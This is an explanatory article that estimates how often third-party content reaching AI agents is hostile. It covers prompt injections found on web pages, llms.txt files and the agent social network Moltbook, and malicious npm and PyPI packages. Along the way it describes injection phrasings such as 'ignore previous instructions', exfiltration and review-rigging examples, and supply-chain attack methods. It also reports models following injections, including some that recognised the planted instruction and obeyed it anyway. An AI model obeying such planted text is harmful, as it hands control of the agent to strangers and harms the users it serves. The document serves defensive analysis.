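# How Much an AI Agent Should Trust Third-Party Instructions, Given Measured Rates of Hostile Content

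## What is third-party content, and what does it mean for an agent to trust it?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a web browser, a command-line shell or a mail client. Its principals are the parties whose instructions it should follow, usually the user who set the task and the business that deployed the agent. Third-party content is any text, code or tool that reaches the agent from anyone other than a principal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, makes the same distinction. It says that web pages, search results and tool outputs do not come from a principal, even when the agent fetched them for one.

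Nearly all third-party content is harmless, but a small share is meant to steal, sabotage or mislead. How much an agent should trust third-party content depends partly on the size of that share and on what "trust" means, because the word covers several different acts.

### One bug fix and the strangers in it

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks a coding agent to find out why the orders page crashes on certain dates, and to fix it.

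The agent starts with the README, the text file that introduces a software project and explains how to set it up. The shop runs on an open-source program, so this file is the first text the agent reads that was written by strangers: the program's maintainers, and perhaps outside contributors whose edits they accepted. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, found that agents treat READMEs as trusted guidance for the task. This is unsurprising, since READMEs are meant to give setup instructions.

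Next the agent searches the web and opens a forum answer. A second stranger, known only by a username and unconnected to the project, has posted a few lines of code and advised switching to another date library.

The agent fetches the latest error message from the shop's monitoring service to see the crash itself. Error messages often repeat what a visitor typed, and some services accept reports from almost anybody. This entry point is the easiest to overlook because an error message looks like the machine's own output. The Hacker News (2026) described research by the security company Tenet Security on one such service, Sentry. Websites that use Sentry include the credential for submitting error reports in their public code, so an outsider can write a report that an agent receives as if the application had produced it.

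Finally, the agent installs the date library from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. This brings in code from the library's author and usually from other strangers too, because most packages depend on other packages, which npm also installs. Until this summer, npm automatically ran any setup scripts in those packages. Version 12 turned this off by default (Gooding, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, July 2026). The library's ordinary code still runs as soon as the shop's program uses it.

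The owner wrote one sentence. Almost everything else that shaped the repair came from people the owner has never met.

### Believing, following, running

An agent believes a statement when it takes it as true and reasons from it. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) includes a test case in which an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The buyer's evidence puts the refund at $1,074.99, while the platform's order record authorizes $899.99. If the agent believes the buyer's evidence, it overpays by $175. The loss is limited to the one decision for which the agent used the claim, and a second source can expose the error.

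Following an instruction is riskier, because a stranger's text then determines what the agent does next. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, contrast "bake at 350°F" with "email all data", two instructions that an agent might find on an outside page. The damage from following the second depends on what the agent can access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this as an outsider exercising the user's authority, which becomes more severe the more authority is available at that moment.

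Once a program starts, the model no longer controls what happens. The program does what its author wrote, with the privileges of the account that started it. On March 31, 2026, an attacker who had hijacked a maintainer's npm account published two malicious versions of Axios, a widely used library for web requests. Installing either version downloaded and started a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the machine. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), writing for the security company Datadog, estimated that the attack window lasted roughly three hours. A developer or agent could have installed the trojan during that window without following any suspicious advice. Reading text more carefully would not have helped, because the package name and the account that published it were both correct.

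When an AI model trusts third-party text, it can endanger people who trust the software its operator publishes. The software developer Simon Willison described a weakness in the AI workflow that the makers of Cline, a coding agent, used to sort incoming bug reports. Text planted in a report could steer the workflow and give an attacker access to the keys for publishing Cline's npm package. Someone did publish an unauthorized version this way, and it installed an extra program on users' machines.

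### Why a model can take data for instructions

Older computer systems had a similar weakness, and engineers mostly repaired it. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes how the telephone network once carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a caller could operate the switches by whistling. In the 1980s, engineers moved the control signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent this by writing queries so that the database never treats a visitor's input as a command.

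A language model has no separate channel for instructions. It receives the business's instructions, the user's request, the README and the error message as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the fix for SQL injection has no equivalent in language models, because a model only predicts the next token and has no internal distinction between data and instructions.

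Developers label the parts of a model's input and train the model to give some labels priority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much those labels affect whose words a model takes a passage to be. They measured this with probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity. In a short conversation about gardening, the probes gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure stayed at 85% when the whole conversation was relabeled as the user's words, so the style of the text outweighed the label. This test used one small open model, but the pattern held in others. Confusion about whose words a passage was also predicted whether attacks worked. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest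 to 70% where it was highest.

Agent software sometimes presents third-party text as the user's. Many projects now include a file of instructions for coding agents. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code places this file in a user message, with a notice that the model must follow it exactly, while the project's code arrives later as tool output. In the shop example, the strangers who maintain the program would have written that file, but the model would receive it in a user message.

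Prompt injection exploits this weakness through text placed in third-party content to make a model follow the text's author instead of the model's principal. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application. Such a line may not work, so *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) separates the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. A count of injected web pages measures only presence.

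Researchers disagree about what counts as prompt injection. The false refund claim contains no command, yet Zhang and colleagues count it, because the buyer has no authority over the amount. If the user had asked only what reason the buyer gave, a false reason would be ordinary misinformation, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer. Siu and colleagues count a case only if the resulting action fails to serve the user's task, and one of their own examples shows the problem with this. An agent is ordering ingredients for dinner, and a line on the recipe page tells it which payment card to use. They call following that line a security violation, because only the user may choose the card. But they also accept that paying serves the task, and their formal conditions allow an outside source to influence an action that does. The test of authority works better here, because a recipe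 site has no authority over which card the user pays with.

### Hostile instructions and merely unrequested ones

Plenty of text addressed to AI systems is not an attack. Google's scan of public web pages, published in April 2026, found injected instructions that included pranks to change a chatbot's tone, requests to add context to a summary, promotion of the site owner's business, and notices asking AI systems to stay away. A small number aimed at theft or deleting files. In software projects, instructions from strangers are routine. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of the instruction files just described, found at least one rule in 98.2% of the repositories with such files. Typical rules concern writing tests or verifying work before declaring it finished.

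An instruction written in good faith can still be wrong. A line such as "Use print() for progress messages" may describe the code as it was a year ago, and an agent that follows it today will write code that doesn't fit the project.

Many defenses handle these differences badly. According to *AlignSentinel* (2026), existing detectors often flag instructions that fit the user's task along with those that would override it. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) adds that a useful instruction and a harmful one can appear in the same document, and that most defenses would reject both.

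Even if hostile instructions are rare, an agent should not simply follow whatever it finds, because a harmless instruction can still lead it to do something the user did not ask for. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an experiment in which an email assistant received ordinary business messages, some of which mentioned that an automatic reply would be fine. When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should have sent nothing, but the model Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply in 49.8% of cases. When the user had asked it to confirm receipt, a reply was appropriate, and the model sent one 97.3% of the time. These neutral messages contained nothing false or malicious in either condition, so only the user's request determined whether a reply was appropriate.

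A low rate of hostile content makes harm unlikely, but it doesn't give third parties authority over the agent, just as being honest doesn't give a neighbor the right to sell your car. Authority has to come from a principal, who can grant it for a particular purpose, for example by telling the agent to follow the setup steps in the README. Within that purpose, the rate of hostile content matters a great deal.

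### From a base rate to a probability

The base rate is the share of items in a stated population that are hostile. The prior is the probability of hostility that an agent assigns to one item before examining it. The prior can differ from the base rate of the whole population. For a library with ten years of releases, the rate among established packages is a better prior than the rate across the whole registry. The prior should be much higher for a package whose name differs by one letter from a famous package's name.

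Evidence turns the prior into a posterior, the probability after examination. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change, and it is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that an item is hostile divided by the probability that it is harmless:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | hostile) / P(evidence | harmless)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how often the evidence appears among hostile items with how often it appears among harmless ones.

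In an invented example, one package in 1,000 is hostile, and a scanner flags 80% of hostile packages and 2% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 packages, it flags 80 of the 100 hostile ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. A flagged package therefore has just under a 4% chance of being hostile, which is almost forty times the chance before the flag, but it is still probably harmless. The flag multiplies the odds of hostility by 40 (its likelihood ratio), so if one package in ten were hostile, a flagged package would have an 82% chance of being hostile.

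Evidence that appears equally often in both groups has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves an agent's prior unchanged. Some detectors come close to this on difficult material, so their verdicts add little to the prior. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested whether two injection classifiers from Meta could tell emails with an unfounded claim of authority from neutral ones. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

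A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 2% in the invented example. Its precision is the share of flagged items that are hostile, just under 4%. A detector can do very well on one measure and poorly on the other. For example, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases typical of prompt injection. The phrases turned up on 20,350 pages, and manual review confirmed injections on 9,676 of them. The search wrongly flagged only about one page in 110,000, yet more than half of the flagged pages were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Even the confirmed pages were not all hostile, because the reviewers counted any text that worked as an instruction to an AI system, whatever its author's intent.

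## How many web pages carry hostile instructions for AI agents?

In October 2025, about eight public web pages in a million contained an explicit prompt injection, and most of these injections targeted the programs that copy web text for AI companies. This rate is calculated from counts by Khodayari and colleagues, who searched 1.2 billion web addresses. Google has scanned more pages but has not published how many injections it found. The rate of eight in a million is a lower bound for all kinds of prompt injection combined. Injections that could seriously harm an agent's user are much rarer, at least among those the search could find.

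### One page in 124,000

Common Crawl, a nonprofit, publishes archives of billions of web pages. The researchers processed about half of its October 2025 archive, which covered 24.8 million hosts (a host is one named server, such as shop.example.com). They gathered injection phrases from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations, then added variants using synonyms, such as "ignore previous commands" for "ignore previous instructions". This gave them 3,963 phrases.

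Two reviewers then grouped matches with the same wording and surroundings and opened representative pages in a browser to remove false alarms. They made an exception for HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with each page and a browser doesn't display. They counted any match in a header as an injection, since such a phrase has no ordinary use there.

They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts. That is one in every 124,000 pages and one in every 87,000 hosts.

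The page rate depends heavily on a few site owners. A server can attach the same header to everything it sends, so one person's decision may affect thousands of pages. In the researchers' larger collection, which adds pages from two other sources, 54 templates account for 95% of the total, and a template asking for a story about a given subject appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts.

Site operators wrote 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. Another 18% came from people who supply content to a platform, such as employers posting job advertisements. Visitors wrote the remaining 2%, in comments and forum posts. Visitors' injections matter most to an agent reading a forum answer on a respectable site. They appeared on only 127 pages, or about one in nine million, but those pages were spread over 81 hosts, more than a quarter of all the hosts with injections. An agent therefore can't assume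 that visitors' posts are safe because the site has a good reputation.

Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains and most concentrated among those ranked between 100,000 and a million. Job boards, web hosts and shops had higher rates of injection even near the top of the ranking, while banks and airlines had low rates.

### What the injections were for

To study what the injections were meant to do, Khodayari and colleagues added 2,046 pages from Censys and Shodan, two search services for internet-connected servers. This brought the collection to 15,387 injections. The added pages can't be used to estimate how common injections are, because the researchers found them by searching for injection phrases. The rows below add up to more than 15,387 because one injection can have several purposes.

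| Purpose | Injections | Pages | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 | Do not train on this content |
| Bot identification | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 | If you are an AI, include a given phrase in your reply |
| Override, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 | Drop the current task and do an unrelated one |
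| Reputation manipulation | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 | Give only a positive review |
| Data exfiltration | 13 | 10 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or secret keys |

Many people who write these injections are defending their own work. Site owners have long used a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone, but AI crawlers don't always comply, and an injection is an easy way to retaliate. In one text in the collection, the writer orders the model to return random numbers, then declares that anyone who trains on the site gives up all their intellectual property. Injections that identify bots are often defensive too. An employer may hide a line in a job advertisement telling AI systems to begin any application with "I AM A BOT", which exposes automated applicants.

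Text written defensively can still harm a user. An agent summarizing the page for a user receives the same words as a crawler, and if it obeys them, the user gets random numbers. The user would notice, though, and would lose little beyond the summary.

Far fewer injections ask for something with serious consequences. The disruption row includes 157 injections, on 141 pages, that contain commands, such as to delete a computer's files or a database's tables. Adding the ten exfiltration pages gives at most 151 pages. Even if all of them were in the Common Crawl sample, the rate would be about one page in eight million. Some of these injections are plainly jokes, such as a request to email the model's prompt data with a limerick about cheese.

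Reputation manipulation is more common and harder for the user to notice. One example is an instruction for a hiring tool to give a candidate full marks in every category and subtract five points from everyone else. Adding this group to the commands and exfiltration attempts raises the upper bound to roughly 1.2 pages per million. The higher figure matters for an agent that compares products or job candidates, because a biased recommendation looks much like an honest one.

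### What a phrase search cannot find

All these numbers cover only text that resembles attacks somebody had already described. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found try to override the model's task, but they had searched largely for phrases that do this, so the result is weak evidence about injections in general. The search would have missed a false refund claim like the one described earlier, because it contains no such phrase. It would also have missed instructions in unfamiliar wording, in most languages other than English, or inside images.

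A site can also show different pages to different visitors. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server had classified Common Crawl's crawler as an AI bot, and 136 of them had. A server that can classify visitors this way could send an injection to one company's shopping agent and an ordinary page to everyone else, and no public archive would contain the injection.

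The search may have missed an unknown number of injected pages, so the rate of eight per million is a lower bound. The ceilings calculated above apply only to injections of the kind the search phrases could catch.

Security companies that went looking for hostile pages have found more serious cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that Forcepoint found text on live pages meant to commit financial fraud, destroy data and steal access keys for online services. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes sites that Zscaler caught hiding text to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, has classified attackers' aims using real cases from its own monitoring data. These reports show that criminals have begun to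 try this on the open web, but they give no rate because nobody counted the harmless pages alongside the hostile ones.

### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They sampled 100 different injections, each with a page on which it appeared, and asked 13 models to summarize the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials, and the researchers read every response. The models included small open ones with under a billion parameters, Llama 3.1, several versions of Qwen 3.5, Mistral Small, DeepSeek V3.2, and two whose sizes are not public, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini.

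The models followed the injection in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The format of the page mattered a good deal:

| Format given to the model | Followed the injection | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

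Small models did worst, at 8.0% on plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The researchers' explanation is that markup shows the model that a passage is hidden, for instance as white text on a white background. Once software strips the markup, the hidden passage looks like any other paragraph.

The high failure rates lower these figures, because a model that fails on a long page cannot follow any instructions in it. Leaving out the failed trials raises the HTML figure only to about 1.4% and the raw figure to 0.3%. The corrected rates may still be slightly low, because the small models, which followed instructions most often, also failed most often. But plain text is still clearly the riskiest format.

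GPT-5.4 and Seed 2.0 mini pointed out the injection in a quarter of their trials and followed it in only 5 of 800. But across all the models, there were six cases in which a model identified the malicious instruction and carried it out anyway, for example by switching to German.

These percentages are not a reliable guide to how agents in general behave. The models wrote one summary each and had no tools, so the trials measured changes in their text, not their actions. The injections on real pages are also mostly crude. Results were much worse against attacks that testers designed for the purpose. Andrews cites Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude for Chrome, an agent that operates a browser, in which attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protections and 11.2% with them. Newer models, however, may resist crude injections better than the ones in the trials.

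Whether an agent follows instructions it finds on a site also depends on what the user asked for. Andrews placed test instructions in HTTP headers and gave Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku everyday tasks, such as checking whether a site was working. The models found the instructions and by default did not act on them. When the user's request told them to follow the site's directions, they obeyed in 7 of 9 runs. Nine runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the change is what one would expect if the models take their authority from the user, who had extended it to the site.

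### Google's scan and the question of growth

Google searched the same kind of archive, in monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. It first looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, but here too most of the matches were harmless discussions of the subject. It therefore had its model Gemini judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the document around it, and then had people check the results.

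The scan gives no counts, so it cannot confirm the rate of eight per million, but it does support the view that the injections are amateur work. Many were pranks, and one site tried to lure AI systems to a second page that streams endless text, presumably to waste their owners' resources. Google found that the few attempts at theft made little use of the more effective methods security researchers had published in 2025, and it judged the commands to delete files unlikely to succeed. It concluded that attackers had not yet used the published research at scale.

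Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. This increase is hard to interpret without the underlying counts, since a rise from 50 cases to 66 would give the same percentage. If that pace held for a full year, the number would triple, from one page in eight million to a rate still below one in two million. Such pages would therefore take years to become common at this pace. A change in the attackers' methods could matter sooner, and Google expects the scale and sophistication of attacks to increase.

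The persistence figures from Khodayari and colleagues don't show whether the total is growing. Of the pages with injections in October 2025 that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 66% already had one then. Many injections therefore last, but the sample leaves out every page whose owner had removed the text before October. When the researchers checked again in January 2026, about a third of the injections in the displayed part of a page had gone, often because a job advertisement or other listing had closed.

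### Newer scans of text written for machines

Several studies published since August 2026 have examined parts of the web where site owners now openly address AI systems. They found a lot of text written for these systems, but very few attacks in it.

Andrews, who works for the security company Signals Corps, read the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 archive. She found 7,959 sites that sent a header intended for AI systems. Nearly all of these headers pointed to another resource, most often a file called llms.txt. Thirty of the 7,959 sites, or about one in 265, sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks.

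The llms.txt file is a proposed convention for giving AI systems a short guide to a site's pages. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* analyzed 584,107 of these files. The crawler had requested them from a large random sample of hosts it had recently reached, along with some hosts already known to have one. Plugins and templates had produced about two thirds of the files. The accompanying report, *What is actually inside llms.txt*, lists ten files that matched its strictest test for attempts to override a model's instructions. The researchers read all ten and judged four to be genuine. One belonged to a security researcher who looks for software flaws, two were protests, and one was labeled a training policy and instructed models to ignore their instructions and fetch another address.

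Four files in 584,107 is about seven per million, close to the rate for ordinary pages, though with only four cases the agreement may be luck. Andrews's company also read the llms.txt responses of 113,457 sites and found two injection attempts, or about 18 per million. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two rates. Milder pressure is much more common. Common Crawl counted 3,793 files that steer the reading model, for example toward certain pages, and another 102 that go further and promote the site's owner. The test was again a list of phrases. Common Crawl regards its counts of injections as probably too low, according to Search Engine Journal's *Some Sites Use llms.txt Like robots.txt, Common Crawl Finds* (2026).

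Ordinary web spam is far more common than all of this. About 1.2% of the files, roughly 7,000, contained words typical of spam, mostly for gambling. Some of those will be from legitimate businesses, but not enough to change the comparison with the four overrides. A search for prompt injections also doesn't measure how often an agent will encounter fake login pages or infected downloads, because these don't need to contain text addressed to an AI system.

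A page can also be dangerous without a hostile author. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a scan of 6,214 domains belonging to defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. Of the 8,265 llms.txt and llms-full.txt files found (the second is a longer version of the first), 120 mentioned a software package or domain name that nobody had registered. Anyone could register such a name and choose what an agent following the file would receive. The researchers registered a few of the names and published packages that reported back when a machine ran them, and the first report arrived within an hour.

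That is 1.5% of the files, about two thousand times the rate of genuine overrides in Common Crawl's sample. The ratio is only a rough guide because the samples differ, and large technology companies publish more installation instructions than restaurants do. But for a coding agent, stale instructions on an honest company's site may well be a more common danger than malicious ones. Checking who controls the package would catch these stale instructions, even though checking the author's intentions would not.

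### Social media, email and Moltbook

Common Crawl's crawler skips sites that require a login or forbid crawling, so it misses most social media. Google says researchers have observed prompt injections on social media, and it has left those for a separate study.

Crawlers can't read mailboxes either, and the rate for public pages is a poor starting estimate for email. An attacker who plants text on a website has to wait for an agent to visit, whereas one who sends an email, a CV or a customer support message reaches the chosen victim directly. Khodayari and colleagues found, on public pages, 48 injections promoting job candidates, but most CVs are never posted publicly.

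More is known about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and that Meta bought in March. All of its content is text written by strangers for agents to read. The published figures are far higher than those for the web, though they measure different things.

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) examined 39,026 posts by agents running OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and classified 7,173 of them (18.4%) as containing language that could prompt another agent to act. It used a word list that did not separate harmful advice from useful advice, so the 18.4% covers instructions of any kind, not only harmful ones. *Form Without Function* (2026) classified 27.6% of posts and comments (688,418 items) as toxic, manipulative or malicious. That total includes abuse and manipulation whether or not they would lead an agent to act.

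*The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), a dataset collected by watching the site, provides the closest count of prompt injections, reporting 9,247 posts that contain one. That is almost as many posts on a single website as the number of pages with injections that Khodayari and colleagues found across 1.2 billion addresses. Some of the 9,247 may be false alarms, because agent security was among the most popular topics on Moltbook, and a post that quotes an attack to discuss it can look like an attack. Even if most were false alarms, the rate would be far above that of the ordinary web.

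The hostile posts tend to be direct. In one example from *When Agents Talk* (2026), a post offered a new skill (a downloadable folder of instructions for agents) with a command to install it from an outside server. Another told agents to use their own Moltbook access keys to cast three votes immediately. In a third, the poster tried to get secrets by remarking that its owner shared keys all the time. People wrote some of this material themselves, since a human could post through an agent's account by running a script. Moltbook added a test to verify agents in early February, so figures from the first days may not describe the site today.

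In *Form Without Function*, ten of the site's authors also produced 20.5% of all the toxic, manipulative and malicious items. Readers' votes did not identify them, as the ten received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Much of the worst material was in comments under harmless posts. An agent reading such a site would learn more from an author's record than from a post's popularity or the tone of a thread's first message.

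## How many npm and PyPI packages are malicious?

In May 2026, the largest open database of malicious packages held about 226,000 records for npm and PyPI, the main public registry for Python. The npm records equal about 5% of the number of packages now on npm, and the PyPI records equal about 1.4% of the number on PyPI. The danger of installing a package today is much lower than these percentages suggest, because the registries remove malicious packages once someone reports them, and about 70% of the npm records seem to describe spam published to earn cryptocurrency rewards. Hardly anyone installed most of the others. The largest exposures come from a small number of popular packages that attackers took over for a few hours.

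### How a malicious package gets onto a machine and runs

In a typical attack through npm, a package's setup script reads the access keys saved on the developer's machine and sends them to an outside server. Versions of npm before 12 still run these scripts by default, and attackers have also put commands in other files. The *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* from Sonatype, which sells software security tools, describes a June campaign that used binding.gyp, a file with instructions for compiling a package. A scanner that checked only setup scripts would have missed it.

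Python packages come in two forms, source and ready-built. A source package can include a program called setup.py, which runs during installation. A ready-built package runs none of its own code during installation, but it can include a .pth file that makes Python run code every time Python starts.

Attackers have three main ways to get such code installed. One is typosquatting, in which they publish a malicious package under a name that resembles a popular package's. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* gives the example of events-channel, which imitates the standard Node.js module events.

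Dependency confusion exploits companies that use private packages. The attacker publishes a public package with the same name as a private one and a very high version number, and an installer that checks both public and private registries may install the public one. Sonatype found one such campaign with 176 packages.

In an account takeover, an attacker gains control of a maintainer's account, or of the automated process that publishes a genuine package, and adds malware to a new version. Existing users may then receive the malware as an ordinary update. The March attack on Axios was an account takeover.

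Takeovers of existing packages are a minority of cases, though they get most of the publicity. They made up less than 10% of OpenSourceMalware's weekly reports for most of the first quarter of 2026, before a series of worms raised the share. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also says that most malware on PyPI arrives as new packages.

### What the databases count

The 226,000 records come from OSV, an open database of reports on software flaws and malicious packages. Twinkle, an AI agent that writes for the security researcher Matt Suiche's blog, downloaded the npm and PyPI records in May 2026 and searched them for words such as "backdoor" and "stealer". About 214,000 npm records and 12,000 PyPI records matched. This search can also match ordinary flaws whose descriptions mention a malicious user, so the PyPI number may be slightly high. OpenSourceMalware's own database had a similar number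 of PyPI packages, 10,940, at about the same time.

These records are weak evidence for Twinkle's further conclusion that typosquatting is uncommon. Only 84 npm and 79 PyPI records mentioned it, but all of Twinkle's searches for particular techniques together matched fewer than 1% of the npm records, so most records evidently contain little information about how the package worked.

*Amazon Inspector Security Research* describes a program at Amazon Web Services (AWS) that combines automated scanning with review by analysts. By May 13, 2026, it had identified 188,538 malicious packages on npm and 12 on PyPI. The PyPI count can't be used to estimate how much malware PyPI has, because AWS reported all 12 packages in that same week and had apparently only just begun to cover PyPI.

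The npm total includes more than 150,000 packages that AWS attributes to a single token-farming campaign. People published packages with little or no useful code to earn cryptocurrency tokens from a scheme that rewards open-source developers. These packages clutter the registry, but they were not built to steal from whoever installs them. AWS's more recent counts are far smaller, with 619 npm packages in April 2026.

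*A Time Series Analysis of Malware Uploads to Programming Language Ecosystems* (Ruohonen and Saddiqa, 2025) reports 20,481 npm malware records and 8,966 PyPI records in OSV in April 2025. Over the next 13 months, the npm count grew tenfold and the PyPI count grew by about a third.

Calculating shares from these counts requires the size of each registry. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports about 4.2 million names on npm and 857,000 on PyPI in July 2026. For the earlier records, *Detecting and Characterizing Low and No Functionality Packages in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025) reports over 3.5 million packages on npm in July 2025, and *CHASE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious Python packages, reports nearly 640,000 on PyPI.

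| | npm | PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious-package records, April 2025 | 20,481 | 8,966 |
| Relative to the size of the registry | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Malicious-package records, May 2026 | about 214,000 | about 12,000 |
| Relative to the size of the registry | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| The same, without 150,000 token-farming packages | 1.5% | 1.4% |

PyPI had a higher share of malicious packages than npm before token-farming packages flooded npm. Excluding those packages, the two registries now have about equal shares, although the remaining npm records may include other spam.

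Some companies report much higher totals. Sonatype had logged 1.8 million malicious packages across all registries by the end of June 2026, eight times the OSV total for npm and PyPI. Its definition of malicious includes abuse of the registry itself and "potentially unwanted applications". According to Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q4 2025*, nearly 89% of the malicious packages it logged in 2025 came in the last three months of the year, mostly from one automated campaign. Such totals are a poor measure of danger because they mainly reflect how fast a script can publish packages.

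### How many a user could install today

The shares in the table compare every malicious package recorded over several years with the packages that exist now, so they don't measure an agent's chance of installing a malicious package today. The recorded total includes packages that have since been removed. npm removes reported packages so thoroughly that, to build the test collection for *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), researchers had to recover 4,547 malicious versions from outside copies of the registry.

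Nobody has published the number of malicious packages available at a given moment, but PyPI's figures allow a rough estimate for PyPI. PyPI (2025) processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, or about 5.5 a day, and handled 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. If each report concerned a different malicious package that stayed available for a week, about 38 malicious packages would be available at any time. piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026) counted 736,344 packages with at least one version, so those 38 would be about one package in 19,000. If each stayed available for a month instead, about one in 4,500 would be malicious.

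The estimate could be too high because several people may report the same package, as 13 did in one case this year. Some malware also goes unnoticed for a long time, which could make the estimate too low. *CHASE* cites a package that stole keys for Amazon's cloud service and remained on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024.

New packages are much riskier than average. PyPI gained more than 130,000 projects in 2025, so if nearly all the reports concerned new projects, up to about one in 65 of them was reported as malware. That rate is a sensible prior for a package created last week, but it is too high for an established one.

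### Why npm has so many more records than PyPI

Most of the gap between npm's 214,000 and PyPI's 12,000 comes from token farming and from npm having about five times as many packages. PyPI has also taken steps against hostile uploads. It checks new project names for likely typosquats and has blocked registrations from email domains that spammers used. When trusted security researchers report a package, PyPI can automatically quarantine it, which prevents installation while a person investigates. In March 2024, PyPI temporarily stopped accepting new packages after a mass upload of typosquats.

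Hopper reports that PyPI has one full-time safety employee, supported by volunteers and outside researchers, while users create between 8,000 and 24,000 projects a month (*PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person*, 2026).

These measures probably help, but the counts don't show that a package on PyPI is safer than one on npm. The malicious shares of the two registries are similar when token-farming packages are excluded. Sonatype's figures for the second quarter of 2026 include 2,155 cases of PyPI packages built to steal secrets, and OpenSourceMalware found that malware grew by a larger percentage on PyPI than on npm between January and May.

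### Counting installations

A count of packages gives the same weight to one that nobody uses and one that millions of projects depend on. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023, which averaged 5,000 downloads each. The key-stealing package in *CHASE* had 37,100 downloads in more than three and a half years.

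In March 2026, attackers took over LiteLLM, a popular Python library for calling AI models. PyPI recorded over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes they were available, more than three times the other package's lifetime total.

People and automated systems normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute. PyPI calculated from this that 40% to 50% of the installations during the attack fetched the newest version, which contained the malware. The rest were set to fetch a particular older version and were safe.

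The same numbers give a rate weighted by downloads. At 15 to 20 million installations a week, the 119,000 malicious downloads are between one in 6,500 and one in 8,700 of a year's total. This is the risk for a package that attackers took over that year, which doesn't happen to most packages. If one popular package in ten suffered an attack like LiteLLM's every year, at most about one installation in 65,000 would bring in malware. The one-in-ten figure is an illustration, because the true rate of takeovers among popular packages is unknown. The resulting risk is also per package, and a single install command can fetch hundreds of packages.

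*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) used GitHub's malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 to count established npm packages that turned malicious. A package qualified if it had at least three apparently clean versions that were at least 30 days older than its first malicious one. Over that period, 1,654 packages qualified, or about one in 2,500 of npm's current names, with 4,229 malicious versions among them. These packages came from only 33 incidents, so takeovers come in bursts, and the risk is much lower on an ordinary day than on the day of an attack.

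Most takeovers are also short. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 in detail, ten on npm and two on PyPI, and found that the malicious versions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. The longest known case lasted two and a half days. This is why waiting before installing new versions helps against takeovers.

### Shai-Hulud and the attack on TanStack

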